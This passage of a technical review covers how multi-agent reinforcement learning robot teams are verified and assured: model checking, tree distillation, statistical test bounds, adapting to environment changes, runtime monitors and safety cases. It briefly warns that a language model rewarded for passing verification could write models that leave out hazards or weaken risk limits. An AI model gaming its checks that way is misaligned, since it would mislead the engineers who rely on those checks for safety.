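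The probability of being knocked out was 0.001 for one agent and 0 for the other two, but the probability of a collision was 0.36. The method can therefore find a team failure that checks on individual agents would miss. Gross didn't try to train these agents well, so the collision probability is weak evidence about trained teams in general.

Size is still a problem. The method didn't finish within 24 hours on a complete battle between two agents in a version of the game Pokémon. On the end of a battle, with 20 health points and one healing item left, it finished in under seven minutes using 6,720 states. The full model of that endgame had 31.5 million states and didn't fit in memory.

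The method also doesn't support the R operator, so a plant's engineers would have to add counters for risk and battery use to the state. It treats a randomised policy as if it always took its most probable action. Suppose a robot's network picks Hallway A with probability 0.6 and Hallway D with probability 0.4, using the same hallway in and out. The check would use Hallway A every time and give a total risk of 0.09 for three visits to room 4. If the robot chooses at random, the expected total is 3 × (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.07) = 0.138. The result is valid only if the deployed robot always takes its most probable action.

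A further problem is that a robot trained in a detailed simulator may base its choice on its exact position, which the abstract model doesn't contain. COOL-MC has a feature that could help, which Gross and colleagues use for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. The tool allows every action the policy would take at any fuel level within a range, then computes the best and worst results. For the plant, an engineer could allow every action the network would take anywhere in room 3, and the worst result would cover all those positions. But the tool assumes no formal relation between the simulator and the model it checks, so the engineers must justify that relation themselves.

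### Verifying a decision tree in place of the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study drones that learn to send each other messages. In their main experiment, five drones on a 20 × 20 grid have 200 steps to capture three targets. Each drone sees only what is nearby and can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells. The messages have no meaning at first, and the drones learn how to use them.

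The researchers replace each drone's network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is the nearest target within two cells?" that ends in an action. They then verify the trees:

1. They record 100,000 decisions made by the networks and describe each situation by 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. They fit a tree for each drone. The trees have about 1,800 questions each and agree with the networks on 97.9% of decisions that the researchers held back from the fitting.
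3. They translate the trees into PRISM. Because a tree's answer may be wrong, the model sometimes replaces it with a random action.
4. They compute the collision probability for one pair of drones at a time, using a statistical model of the others, and add up the results for all pairs.

The last step keeps the models small, with about 160,000 reachable states for each pair. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones. The team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Its collision probability was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. One of the two properties it failed required a 50% probability of capturing all three targets, and the drones reached 43.8%.

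These results are about the trees, but the drones fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that connects the two. If a tree disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, then

network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + H × ε

With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing, as they acknowledge. It is weak because a single disagreement may send a drone somewhere the tree would never have taken it. If disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. To prove that the network stays within the 1% limit, H × ε would have to be at most 0.007, so the tree would have to match at least 99.9965% of decisions. With five drones each making a decision at every step, each tree's disagreement rate would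 need to be about five times lower still.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore test the networks in simulation, over 10,000 episodes with five random seeds.

| Property | Trees | Networks | Difference (percentage points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
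| Drones capture all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |

The safety differences are all reported to be within the margins of error, but each is larger than its margin. The trees and networks do behave differently, although here the networks are safer.

The tests are also much better evidence about the networks than the proof. They put the collision rate at about 0.2%, well below the limit, and don't depend on the trees. The trees are more useful for understanding the drones. An engineer can read the 8 to 15 questions that lead to a risky action, or check the trees again with different starting positions. Any new result would still be about the trees, though, and would need new tests to support it.

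Farooq and Iqbal explain the close match on safety by noting that only 7% of the disagreements happen within two cells of another drone. How reassuring this is depends on how often drones are that close. If only 1% of all decisions are made that close to another drone, the trees are wrong in 0.021 × 0.07 / 0.01 ≈ 15% of them, where an error is most likely to cause a collision.

The step from pairs to the whole team has a similar weakness. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the researchers estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair, or 1.68 points in total. Adding this total to the computed collision probability of 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, although the researchers say the probability stays well below 1% even with the error.

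Bacci and Parker's upper bound applies to the network itself, but only for a single agent. For teams of agents that communicate, engineers currently have to rely on an approximation of the networks and test how closely it matches them.

### Robots that act on memory

A robot that can't see the whole plant has to keep a record of what it has seen. Many such robots use a recurrent neural network, which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state at every step. The same observation can then lead to different actions, depending on the hidden state. At the entrance to room 4, a robot may go in if its hidden state records that its teammate left, and wait otherwise.

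Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask in what share of its possible hidden states a robot would choose a bad action in a given situation. Most lists of numbers can't arise from any real history, so the method has to exclude them:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
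2. Train a classifier to recognise hidden states that are possible in a given situation.
3. Draw hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Give each one to the network with the current observation, and count how often it chooses the bad action.

In a small navigation task, an exact calculation gave a share of 1.44% and this method gave 1.42%. Random sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, mostly because it included hidden states that could never occur.

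The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true value. To estimate a share to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, one needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is about 10,400 samples, which a computer can process in a fraction of a second. But a margin 20 times smaller needs 400 times as many samples, or about four million. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare violations.

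The classifier is another source of error. Suppose 10% of the random hidden states are possible, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. For every 10 possible states, it then accepts 0.9 impossible ones, so about 8% of the accepted states are impossible. The margin of error may be too small, because it allows for a classifier error of only one percentage point in this case.

In the team experiment, two agents had to push a box together. The bad action was failing to push when both agents were in position. The average share of bad actions was 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid, with margins of 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points. The true share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.9% on the smaller grid and from zero to 3.9% on the larger one.

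None of these figures is an accident rate, because the method gives rare and common hidden states the same weight. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway with 100 different hidden states and makes a mistake in one of them. The share of hidden states with a mistake is 1%, but if the robot's usual route produces that state, the robot may make the mistake on most of its visits to the doorway.

### When every robot passes and the team fails

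Marzari and Marchesini define a team as safe if every agent meets its own condition, and they score the team by its worst agent. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues use the same definition and note that it lets engineers check the agents separately and in parallel. They list as an open question when such separate checks guarantee that the team is safe.

Two robots are at opposite ends of a narrow corridor that has room for only one of them. Each robot can see whether the corridor is occupied.

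| Condition that each robot meets | Can they collide? | Can they get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter while the corridor is occupied | Yes, if both enter an empty corridor at once | Yes |
| Never enter | No | No |
| Robot 1 may enter at any time; robot 2 enters only after robot 1 has left for good | No | Yes |

Under the first condition, both robots pass their checks and can still collide. Neither has broken its own rule, because the corridor was empty when each decided to enter. The other robot's choice in the same step makes the action dangerous, and a condition on one robot can't refer to that choice.

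The third condition works because every combination of actions it allows is safe. Melcer and colleagues use the same requirement when they split a shield into one part per robot. This partly answers the survey's question, because checking each robot separately is enough if all the combinations that the individual conditions allow are safe. An engineer can test whether the combinations are safe in the abstract model by letting each robot take any action its condition allows and computing the highest possible probability of a collision.

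The box-pushing task is easier because, when both agents are in position, each should push whatever its teammate does. The team's condition therefore splits into one condition per agent, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform in a corridor.

The worst agent's score can also make a team look safer than it is. If each of ten robots makes a mistake with probability 0.01, the worst score is 0.01, but the probability that at least one makes a mistake can be as high as 0.10.

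According to the survey, verification of teams is still at an early stage. Only three of the methods it compares cover more than a single decision, and there are no standard benchmarks for checking whole runs. The survey defines the problem only for fully cooperative teams and leaves open how to verify agents that also compete or that face opponents. Another open question is how to handle coordination that exists only in the agents' hidden states. For example, robot 2 may wait because it has learned that robot 1 usually goes first. No written condition covers this habit, and checking robot 2 alone may not show how much the team depends on it.

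### Searching for coordination failures

Testing avoids most of these difficulties because it involves running the whole team and observing what happens. But failures may be rare, and each test takes time. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes DisQ, a method for picking promising tests.

DisQ is based on the fact that agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same total reward from the same situation. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is wrong about what will happen next, perhaps because it expects its teammate to do something else. The procedure is:

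1. Run 25 random episodes and set a threshold that about 10% of starting states exceed.
2. Generate a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters starting positions that led to low rewards.
3. Find each agent's highest Q-value and add up the differences between all pairs of agents.
4. Run the episode only if the total exceeds the threshold.

The researchers compared this with random testing in four environments, repeating each experiment 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% in random testing. In one task, a "speaker" has to tell a "listener" where to go. When the two agents had trained with separate networks, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, while DisQ with the genetic algorithm found 1,008 in 4,444.

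DisQ didn't always help. In a task where three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, random starts chosen with DisQ led to fewer failures per episode than those chosen without it (3.4% against 5%). In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, DisQ had no real effect. In 63% to 85% of failures in that game, the difference in Q-values never exceeded the threshold, so no version of the method could have predicted them. In a two-agent version of the landmark task, with separately trained networks, 60% of failures showed a difference only after the episode had started, and DisQ checks only the start.

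Defining failure by reward is also a poor way to find accidents. In that two-agent task, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Since only about 5% of episodes counted as failures, roughly nine in ten episodes with a collision counted as passes. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions should define failure by collisions instead, which the method allows.

DisQ would have to be used carefully in the York plant. The robots there use Q-learning, but each earns its own reward for reaching a room, so a difference in their Q-values may only mean that one robot has more rooms left to visit. Gross and colleagues found that DisQ became less useful as individual rewards replaced shared ones. DisQ doesn't work with PPO, the algorithm in Riley's Unity experiment, because PPO doesn't produce Q-values.

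A search like this also can't measure how often a team fails. In the selected speaker and listener episodes, the failure rate was 23%, compared with 5% in random ones. Finding a collision shows engineers that collisions are possible and gives them an example to study, but if the search finds none, they still need tests under normal conditions to estimate the risk.

### What clean test results prove

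Suppose a team fails with probability p in each episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, it is 0.03%. A higher failure rate is possible, but it would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in that many episodes.

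The formula also applies to training runs, with p as the chance that a run produces an unsafe team.

| What the engineers observed without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 training run | 95% |
| 5 training runs | 45% |
| 10 training runs | 26% |
| 59 training runs | 5% |
| 1,500 episodes of one trained team | 0.2% |
| 10,000 episodes of one trained team | 0.03% |

The first four rows are about the training method and the last two are about a particular team. They are easy to confuse because many experiments in this field combine five training runs with thousands of test episodes. Suppose one training run in four produces a team that collides in one episode out of ten. The probability that none of five runs produces such a team is 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24. In that case, engineers could test all five teams for 10,000 episodes without seeing a collision, retrain the robots for a new plant, and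 still have a one in four chance of getting a dangerous team. More test episodes wouldn't reduce that chance. By the same reasoning, Riley's five runs without a breach of the risk limit are compatible with a breach in almost half of all future runs.

If engineers divide 10,000 episodes equally among five trained teams and every episode is clean, the bound of 0.03% applies to the average of the five. Each team ran only 2,000 episodes, so the bound for each is 0.15%. An operator who wants the 0.03% bound for the team that will be used has to run all 10,000 episodes on that team.

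The drone experiment had this design or something close to it. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes. If all the episodes used a single fixed team, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 0.29%, well below the 1% limit. But if the five seeds were five separately trained teams with 2,000 episodes each, all 20 collisions could have come from one team, which would then have a collision rate of 1%. The published margin of ±0.09 percentage points matches the calculation for 10,000 independent episodes of a single team, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

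In their tests of DisQ, Gross and colleagues rightly compare average rewards across the 25 repetitions instead of treating thousands of episodes as independent samples, because the episodes within a repetition depend on each other. However, they pool the episodes when they compare failure counts.

Every bound also depends on the test conditions. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones at random on the grid and warn that their results don't cover drones that start close together. If the grid is divided into 16 blocks of 5 × 5 cells, the probability that all five drones start in the same block is (1/16)⁴, or about 1 in 65,000, so the chance that 10,000 episodes include at least one such start is about 14%. An operator who launches all five drones from the back of a van would begin every mission in a situation that the tests probably never covered.

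Even a low bound on the failure rate per episode may allow too much risk over the whole period of use. At a failure rate of 0.03%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 missions is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%. The example yearly limit for the plant required a risk of at most about 0.2% per patrol. Showing this by testing alone takes about 1,500 patrols without damage, which is practical in a simulator but hardly practical in a radioactive building.

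The calculation also assumes that the engineers test one team once. In practice, they may retrain the robots after a failure and test again until a team passes. Suppose they try 20 teams, each with a true failure rate of 0.03%. Each team has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The team that passes is no safer than the others. To avoid this, engineers can use the early tests to find and fix problems, then choose a team and run a final set of new episodes on it. If that team fails, they have to report the failure along with the results of any team they test afterwards.

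## Keeping the assurance when the environment or the team changes

Premise 5 is that conditions remain as modelled. PRISM's proof covers only one model, with fixed probabilities and a fixed number of robots. If a wall collapses or a robot breaks down, the proof still holds for that model, but the model no longer matches the plant.

### Losing the proof without a visible fault

The model may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the risk of a visit to room 4 through Hallway A was always 0.07, not the 0.03 in the expert's table. Three visits then exceed the risk limit, but the robots still finish about 80% of patrols undamaged (0.93³), compared with 91% if the table were right. One damaged robot in five patrols would be unsurprising under either figure. This is strictly a failure of premise 2, but operators often discover it the same way as a later change and repair it with the same tools.

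The model and the tests may both have been right before the environment changed. A thousand patrols without incident before a leak are no evidence about the plant afterwards, though they may make the operator slower to suspect a problem.

A change in the team can be even harder to notice. Suppose an operator has two teams that trained separately for the same plant. In team A, robot 1 always goes first at narrow doorways, and in team B, robot 2 does. Both teams pass every test. When team A's robot 2 breaks down, the operator replaces it with team B's robot 2. Now both robots try to go first, although each behaves as it did in its tests. A robot that keeps learning during use can gradually cause the same problem, because the tests covered its earlier policy. A shield that prevents collisions whatever the robots choose would still work in both cases, but a proof about one joint policy would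 no longer apply.

### Correcting the model and keeping what the robots learned

The York method has two repairs for an outdated model. In the first, partial policy reuse, a person stays in charge. Riley describes it as a loop:

1. The expert decides whether the abstract policy still holds. If it does, learning continues.
2. If it doesn't, the expert corrects the abstract model and, where necessary, the requirements.
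3. PRISM synthesises a new abstract policy.
4. A program compares the old and new policies line by line. Where two lines have the same starting room, destination and robot, it copies that robot's old Q-values for every position in both rooms.
5. The robots learn under the new constraints, starting from the copied values.

Riley tested this on two Q-learners that had to collect at least four flags in a simulated search-and-rescue building with seven rooms, with a damage risk of at most 20%. He first trained them under a policy that kept them out of rooms A and C, then altered the building as if walls had collapsed. This opened passages from A to C and from C to E and blocked the way from D to E. The new policy sent robot 1 through A and C, so the team could collect all six flags. The program kept the values for rooms B, E and F, which left 131 of the 264 positions to learn.

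In five runs without reuse, the team first found all six flags after an average of 450 episodes and found them reliably after 1,000. In five runs with reuse, it took 150 and 350 episodes. The number of episodes fell proportionally more than the number of positions, perhaps because E and F lie at the end of robot 1's route. Q-learning passes information about rewards from later rooms back to earlier ones, so a robot that has already learned the last rooms can learn the others faster.

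Riley calls this an ideal case and notes that the benefit disappears if the old and new policies have nothing in common. The program also works only with Q-tables. Collecting all six flags used the whole permitted risk of 20%, so any further floor damage that the expert missed would have put the team over its limit.

### Why a matching move may have outdated values

Copied Q-values can be wrong even when the abstract move matches, because a Q-value includes the rewards a robot expects after it leaves the room, and those may have changed. Suppose a robot can go through a doorway to a room worth 10 or take a detour worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doorway has a value of 9. After a collapse further along the route, the next room is worth only 2, so the doorway's true value is 1.8, but the copied value is still 9. With a learning rate of 0.3, the robot has to try the doorway six times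 before its estimate drops below the detour's 3, even if it already has the right value for the next room. If the operator switches learning off after copying, the robot never corrects the estimate.

A hazard can also move within a room. Suppose someone turns the camera at room A in Mason's guarded building, so that the poorly covered spot is now in full view and the spot that was in full view is now poorly covered. The abstract model contains only the lower detection probability, which hasn't changed, so the model and the policy stay the same. Every move matches, and the program copies everything the robot learned, including its habit of crossing at the now exposed spot. The probability of capture on a trip in and out rises from about 0.12 to 0.33.

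Changes in teammates' behavior are the third source of error. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) study teams that face a new objective, where each agent picks its actions using values from a library of earlier policies. They prove that the resulting team can do worse than every policy in the library, even when each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Each stored value is based on teammates behaving as they did when the agent learned it.

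For example, suppose two robots share a lift. Under one old policy, both press "up", and robot 1 later earns 10 and robot 2 earns 4. Under another, both press "down", and robot 1 later earns 4 and robot 2 earns 10. If each robot now follows the policy that earned it more, robot 1 presses "up", robot 2 presses "down", the lift doesn't move and neither earns anything.

Zhao and Li call a switch "safe" if the team earns no less than under any joint policy in the library, and they show that switching the whole team to one jointly trained policy is always safe in this sense. Riley's program compares one robot's moves at a time, so it could copy a value for robot 1 even though robot 2 now uses the same hallway at a different time. An engineer could restrict copying to places where the teammates' relevant moves also match. Without that restriction, the copied values are a reasonable starting point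 for learning, but the new team needs its own tests.

### Robots that update their own constraints

Partial policy reuse begins only when an expert notices that something is wrong. In the second repair, adaptive constraints, the robots detect the problem themselves. Riley's thesis describes the procedure in full and shares material with several conference papers, including *Assured Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Robust Agent-Interaction Adaptability* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022).

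Before training, the expert stores the requirements, the number of robots, their starting positions and a table of the known rooms and routes, with the rewards and risks of each. The robots compare what they observe with this table. When they find a difference, they switch to temporary constraints that keep them in areas the change doesn't directly affect, where they continue learning. Meanwhile, the software updates the table, generates a new PRISM model and checks it against the original requirements. If the software finds a policy that meets the requirements, the robots adopt it; otherwise they stay under the temporary constraints.

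Riley first tried this in the altered search-and-rescue building, giving the robots only the old model, so they had to discover the blocked doorway and the new passages themselves. In five runs of 10,000 episodes, they learned to collect all six flags while keeping the risk below the limit. With fewer episodes, they were more likely to keep pursuing rewards from the old layout.

Riley says learning took more than six times as long as with partial policy reuse. The difference is smaller when measured in actions, because these episodes had only 60 steps. If all 1,550 episodes in the earlier set-up allowed 200 steps, they allowed 310,000 actions in total, compared with 600,000 here, or about twice as many.

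In the second experiment, three neural-network agents started with information about four of the nine rooms and two of the eight cameras in the Unity building. Within 1,000 episodes, they were collecting three flags fairly consistently. Their results then dropped sharply twice as they discovered new areas, but recovered each time. They could see a flag in room D, but getting it meant passing a camera twice, so the verified policy left that flag out. They never explored room I, where the flag was hard to see.

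Riley describes these results as preliminary. The agents always knew which room or hallway they were in, and every flag and camera had a name tag that their sensors could read. A real robot would have to recognise radiation or an unstable floor for itself. The verification also can't cover an agent's first steps into a room that isn't in the model yet, so safety there depends entirely on the sensors.

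The temporary constraints need checking too. Riley doesn't describe verifying them separately, and what is "not directly affected" may still be unsafe. For example, if debris blocks one hallway, both robots may crowd into the other. A robot in room 4 when the alarm comes shouldn't wait there for a new policy. Engineers could use PRISM in advance to find, for each room, a safe waiting place and the risk of getting there.

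Another difficulty is that the procedure reuses the original starting state, which suits training, where each episode starts afresh, but not a change in mid-patrol. Suppose the team has already taken a risk of 0.12 when it detects a change. A new policy with a risk of 0.15 meets the limit of 0.20 on its own, but it brings the risk for the whole patrol to 0.27. The new model must therefore start from the robots' current positions and visit counts, and the new policy must have a risk of at most 0.08.

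Verification also takes time. Riley suggests that future versions could skip verifying the parts of a policy that are still valid. If robot 2's part is unchanged and carries a risk of 0.06, PRISM would look for a policy for robot 1 with a risk of at most 0.14. But this requires great confidence that robot 2's part is unaffected, and a change in robot 1's route may affect it.

### The time between a change and its detection

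Both experiments began with an outdated model, and the building didn't change during training. They therefore don't measure how long a team goes on following a policy after it has become unsafe. The expected harm in that period is roughly

risk per step × number of steps until detection

Suppose a pipe in the plant leaks at 9:00, and each visit to room 5 now carries a 0.05 risk of damage. The robots complete one patrol an hour, with three visits to room 5 per patrol. Their radiation readings stay on board until an engineer downloads them at 13:00.

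| Time | What happens | Visits since the leak | Expected number of damaging visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The pipe leaks | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00 | The first patrol after the leak ends normally | 3 | 0.15 |
| 13:00 | The engineer sees the readings and keeps the robots out of room 5 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 14:00 | PRISM finds a new policy | 12 | 0.60 |

By 13:00, the probability of at least one damaging visit is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. Without the temporary ban on room 5, the hour of verification would have added three visits and raised the expected number of damaging visits by another 0.15. A faster model checker could have prevented at most that increase, whereas earlier detection could have prevented most of the 0.60 damaging visits expected by 13:00.

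If the robots check their own readings and recognise the leak with probability d on each visit, they need 1/d visits on average to recognise it, so the expected number of damaging visits is 0.05/d. This is 0.10 for d = 0.5 and 0.50 for d = 0.1. Even a perfect sensor on a robot can detect the leak only after the robot enters the room, so the first visit still carries its risk. A fixed sensor in room 5 could warn the robots before they enter.

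A hazard that the sensors can't perceive never triggers the update. If the robots have no radiation sensor, 50 patrols will include 150 visits to room 5, and an expected 7.5 of those visits will cause damage. Throughout the patrols, the software will report no difference between the model and the plant.

The robots could work out the higher risk from the damage itself, but only slowly. In the earlier case, the true risk of a visit to room 4 is 0.07 instead of 0.03. Each damaging visit multiplies the odds of the higher figure against the lower one by 0.07/0.03 ≈ 2.3, and each undamaged visit multiplies them by 0.93/0.97 ≈ 0.96. On average, it takes about 150 visits for the evidence to favour the higher figure by 20 to 1. The robots will have had about ten damaging visits by then, so measuring radiation directly with a sensor is far better than counting damaging visits.

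### Losing a robot

Adaptive constraints can't respond properly to the loss of a robot, because the number of robots is a fixed input. If robot 2 breaks down, the software can verify a new policy that still gives robot 2 half the work.

Robot 1 cannot always take over, either. Suppose each robot may use at most 65 units of battery per patrol and currently uses 40. One robot doing all the work might need 80. It would also have to make every visit to room 4 itself, which a limit on each robot's individual risk might rule out.

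An engineer can prepare for a breakdown by adding a marker to the abstract model for each robot, showing whether it is working. With two robots, this multiplies the number of states by four, from 147,456 to 589,824 at most, and the policy then includes a response to a breakdown at any point in the patrol. The engineer needs to know the probability of a breakdown, and the remaining robot needs a way to find out when one happens. For small teams, the engineer could instead verify a separate policy for every possible group of working robots, but a team of ten has 1,023 such groups.

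Training can also prepare robots for faults. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a component called the Switcher, which learns when to make an agent malfunction and which one. The faulty agent then acts at random or in the most harmful way, while its teammates learn to cope. The Switcher incurs a penalty for each fault, so it learns to cause faults only where the team would lose more reward than the penalty. If the penalty is 1, it won't disable a robot in an open corridor where the team would lose 0.1 in reward, but it will at a doorway where the team would lose 3.

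This improved final performance by up to 116.7% in combat tasks from the game StarCraft, 44.6% in a foraging task and 21.4% in a pursuit task. Mguni and colleagues also prove that the training converges for Q-tables and linear approximations, but not for the neural networks in their experiments. The improvements were in reward, so they don't show that the team would stay within a risk limit after a breakdown. The method could still help an engineer choose what to verify. In a traffic task, the Switcher caused most faults at junctions and at entry and exit points, so breakdowns there deserve the most attention in the abstract model.

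### Monitoring the model while the robots work

Formal verification has traditionally assumed that the model represents the real system. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) proposes checking this assumption during use by comparing the model's predictions with what happens next. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), some robots now have verifiers that do this as they move. One of these, Check-VLA, uses a separately trained model whose parameters stay fixed, so further learning by the robot can't alter the standard of comparison. But a fixed model becomes outdated when the building changes. Another verifier, for inspection robots, distinguishes known kinds of failure from situations unlike anything in its data. In the plant, the robots could use a prepared response for a known failure, such as a blocked hallway, and go to a safe place in an unfamiliar situation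 until an expert looks at it.

The alarm threshold has to balance missed changes against false alarms. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 200-step patrol is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Operators would soon ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

A monitor can also warn of a problem before it happens. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a learned model to predict how a group of agents will move and *conformal prediction* to estimate how far the prediction can be trusted. For example, if the predicted distance between two drones was wrong by less than half a metre in 95% of earlier runs, a prediction of two metres means the drones will stay at least 1.5 metres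 apart with a probability of about 0.95.

That calculation assumes that the new run resembles the earlier ones. A wider margin can allow for some difference. If the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is at most 0.02, a margin that covers 97% of simulated runs covers at least 95% of real ones. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their method in a drone-swarm simulator and believe it is the first statistically valid one for multi-agent systems under changed conditions. But someone has to justify the bound on the shift, and the shift caused by a collapsed wall may exceed it.

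*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates, for a single learner, how to repair a specification as well as detect that its assumptions have failed. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet if those assumptions hold. When a checker detects a broken assumption, the software repairs the specification and computes a new shield while the agent is running. It shows people exactly what it changed, which matters because the repair may weaken a guarantee as well as an assumption. Frequent repairs can be slow, and the paper leaves multi-agent systems to future work. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also reports that contracts between agents have not yet reached the scale that practical robots need.

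### Agents that verify their own models

Delgrange proposes agents that build a model of their environment, verify it and revise it for as long as they operate. Some parts of this process already exist, but nobody has demonstrated the full process.

| Part | What earlier work has shown | What Delgrange proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from formal requirements | Some logics can express many tasks and are efficient to learn from | Combining these logics with learned models of the environment |
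| Verification during learning | Shields and similar methods work if an accurate model exists or the problem is small enough | A verifier that tracks its own confidence and directs exploration to where it is low |
| Error of the learned model | Agents can learn a model together with an estimate of its error | Estimates that stay valid as the policy changes |
| New models during use | Language models can help break tasks into parts that a program can check | A language model that writes PRISM programs for unfamiliar situations and corrects them after verification |

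The last part would automate much of what the domain expert does in the York method. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked. The language model revises the specification and writes a new model of the warehouse, and the model checker looks for errors. After several rounds, the robot plans a route with the corrected program. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors may grow from one round to the next.

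Another risk is that the same system writes both the model and the requirements. A program can pass the check even if it leaves out a radiation leak or weakens the limit on risk. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification, which could encourage both errors. Adaptive constraints avoid the second error because the requirements stay fixed. An expert could approve any change to the requirements before the robots act on it, but the robots would then need a safe place to wait for the decision.

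## The safety case: combining evidence from every stage

Someone has to decide whether the two robots may enter the plant. To inform that decision, the engineers have a hazard analysis, a result from PRISM, records of test patrols and a plan for dealing with changes. A safety case combines these in one argument that the team is safe. Each supports a different premise of the argument, and none is enough on its own.

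### From a proof about a model to a claim about robots

A safety case has a claim at the top, which is a statement that can be true or false, such as "these two robots are acceptably safe to patrol this plant". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a model checker's output. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument.

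*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, a log with seven visits to room 4 rebuts the claim that the robots stay within their risk limit. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing the claim. If the engineers discover that they ran PRISM on last month's model file, the proof no longer supports the claim, though the robots may still be within the limit.

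PRISM's output directly supports only a narrow claim, such as "in this model file, this policy has a total risk of 0.09". To conclude anything about the robots, the engineers need the other four premises as claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The properties capture the harms that matter | A hazard analysis that an outside engineer has reviewed | No property covers collisions in the hallways |
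| The model is faithful for those properties, or errs on the safe side | Measurements of radiation and battery use in the plant | Debris has slowed the robots since the measurements |
| The chosen policy meets the properties in the model | PRISM's output for the current model and policy | The query set no limit on risk |
| The team stays within the policy | Logs of test patrols by the final team, with its shield on | The operator plans to switch the shield off |
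| Conditions remain as modelled | Test results for the fixed radiation sensors and their alarm | Room 5 has no sensor |

This case still assumes, for instance, that no bug in PRISM affects the result. The engineers could replace that assumption with evidence by repeating the check in Storm. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a real example, a safety case for an underwater vehicle that includes formal verification of a model of the safety controller alongside the vehicle's safety requirements and arguments.

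Engineers can resolve a defeater by changing the system, adding evidence or narrowing the claim. For room 5, they could install a sensor, show that no pipe there can leak, or limit the claim to periods when the pipes are empty. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that the safety case record each defeater and how the engineers handled it, so that a reviewer can see which doubts they considered. Someone has to explicitly accept any doubts that remain.

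### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out six stages for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Radu Calinescu worked on both AMLAS and the York method. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have just produced. AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted the stages to reinforcement learning in AMLAS-RL.

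| Stage | What engineers do under AMLAS | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its environment, and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into requirements that developers can build and test against | Requirements concern sequences of actions, so they overlap with those of the whole system |
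| 3. Data | Set standards for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data, then produce the datasets | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
| 4. Learning | Train and test the model, and log the design decisions | The log includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | An independent team follows a plan that the developers haven't seen |
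| 6. Deployment | Install the component, test the whole system and log errors | The error log covers sequences of states |

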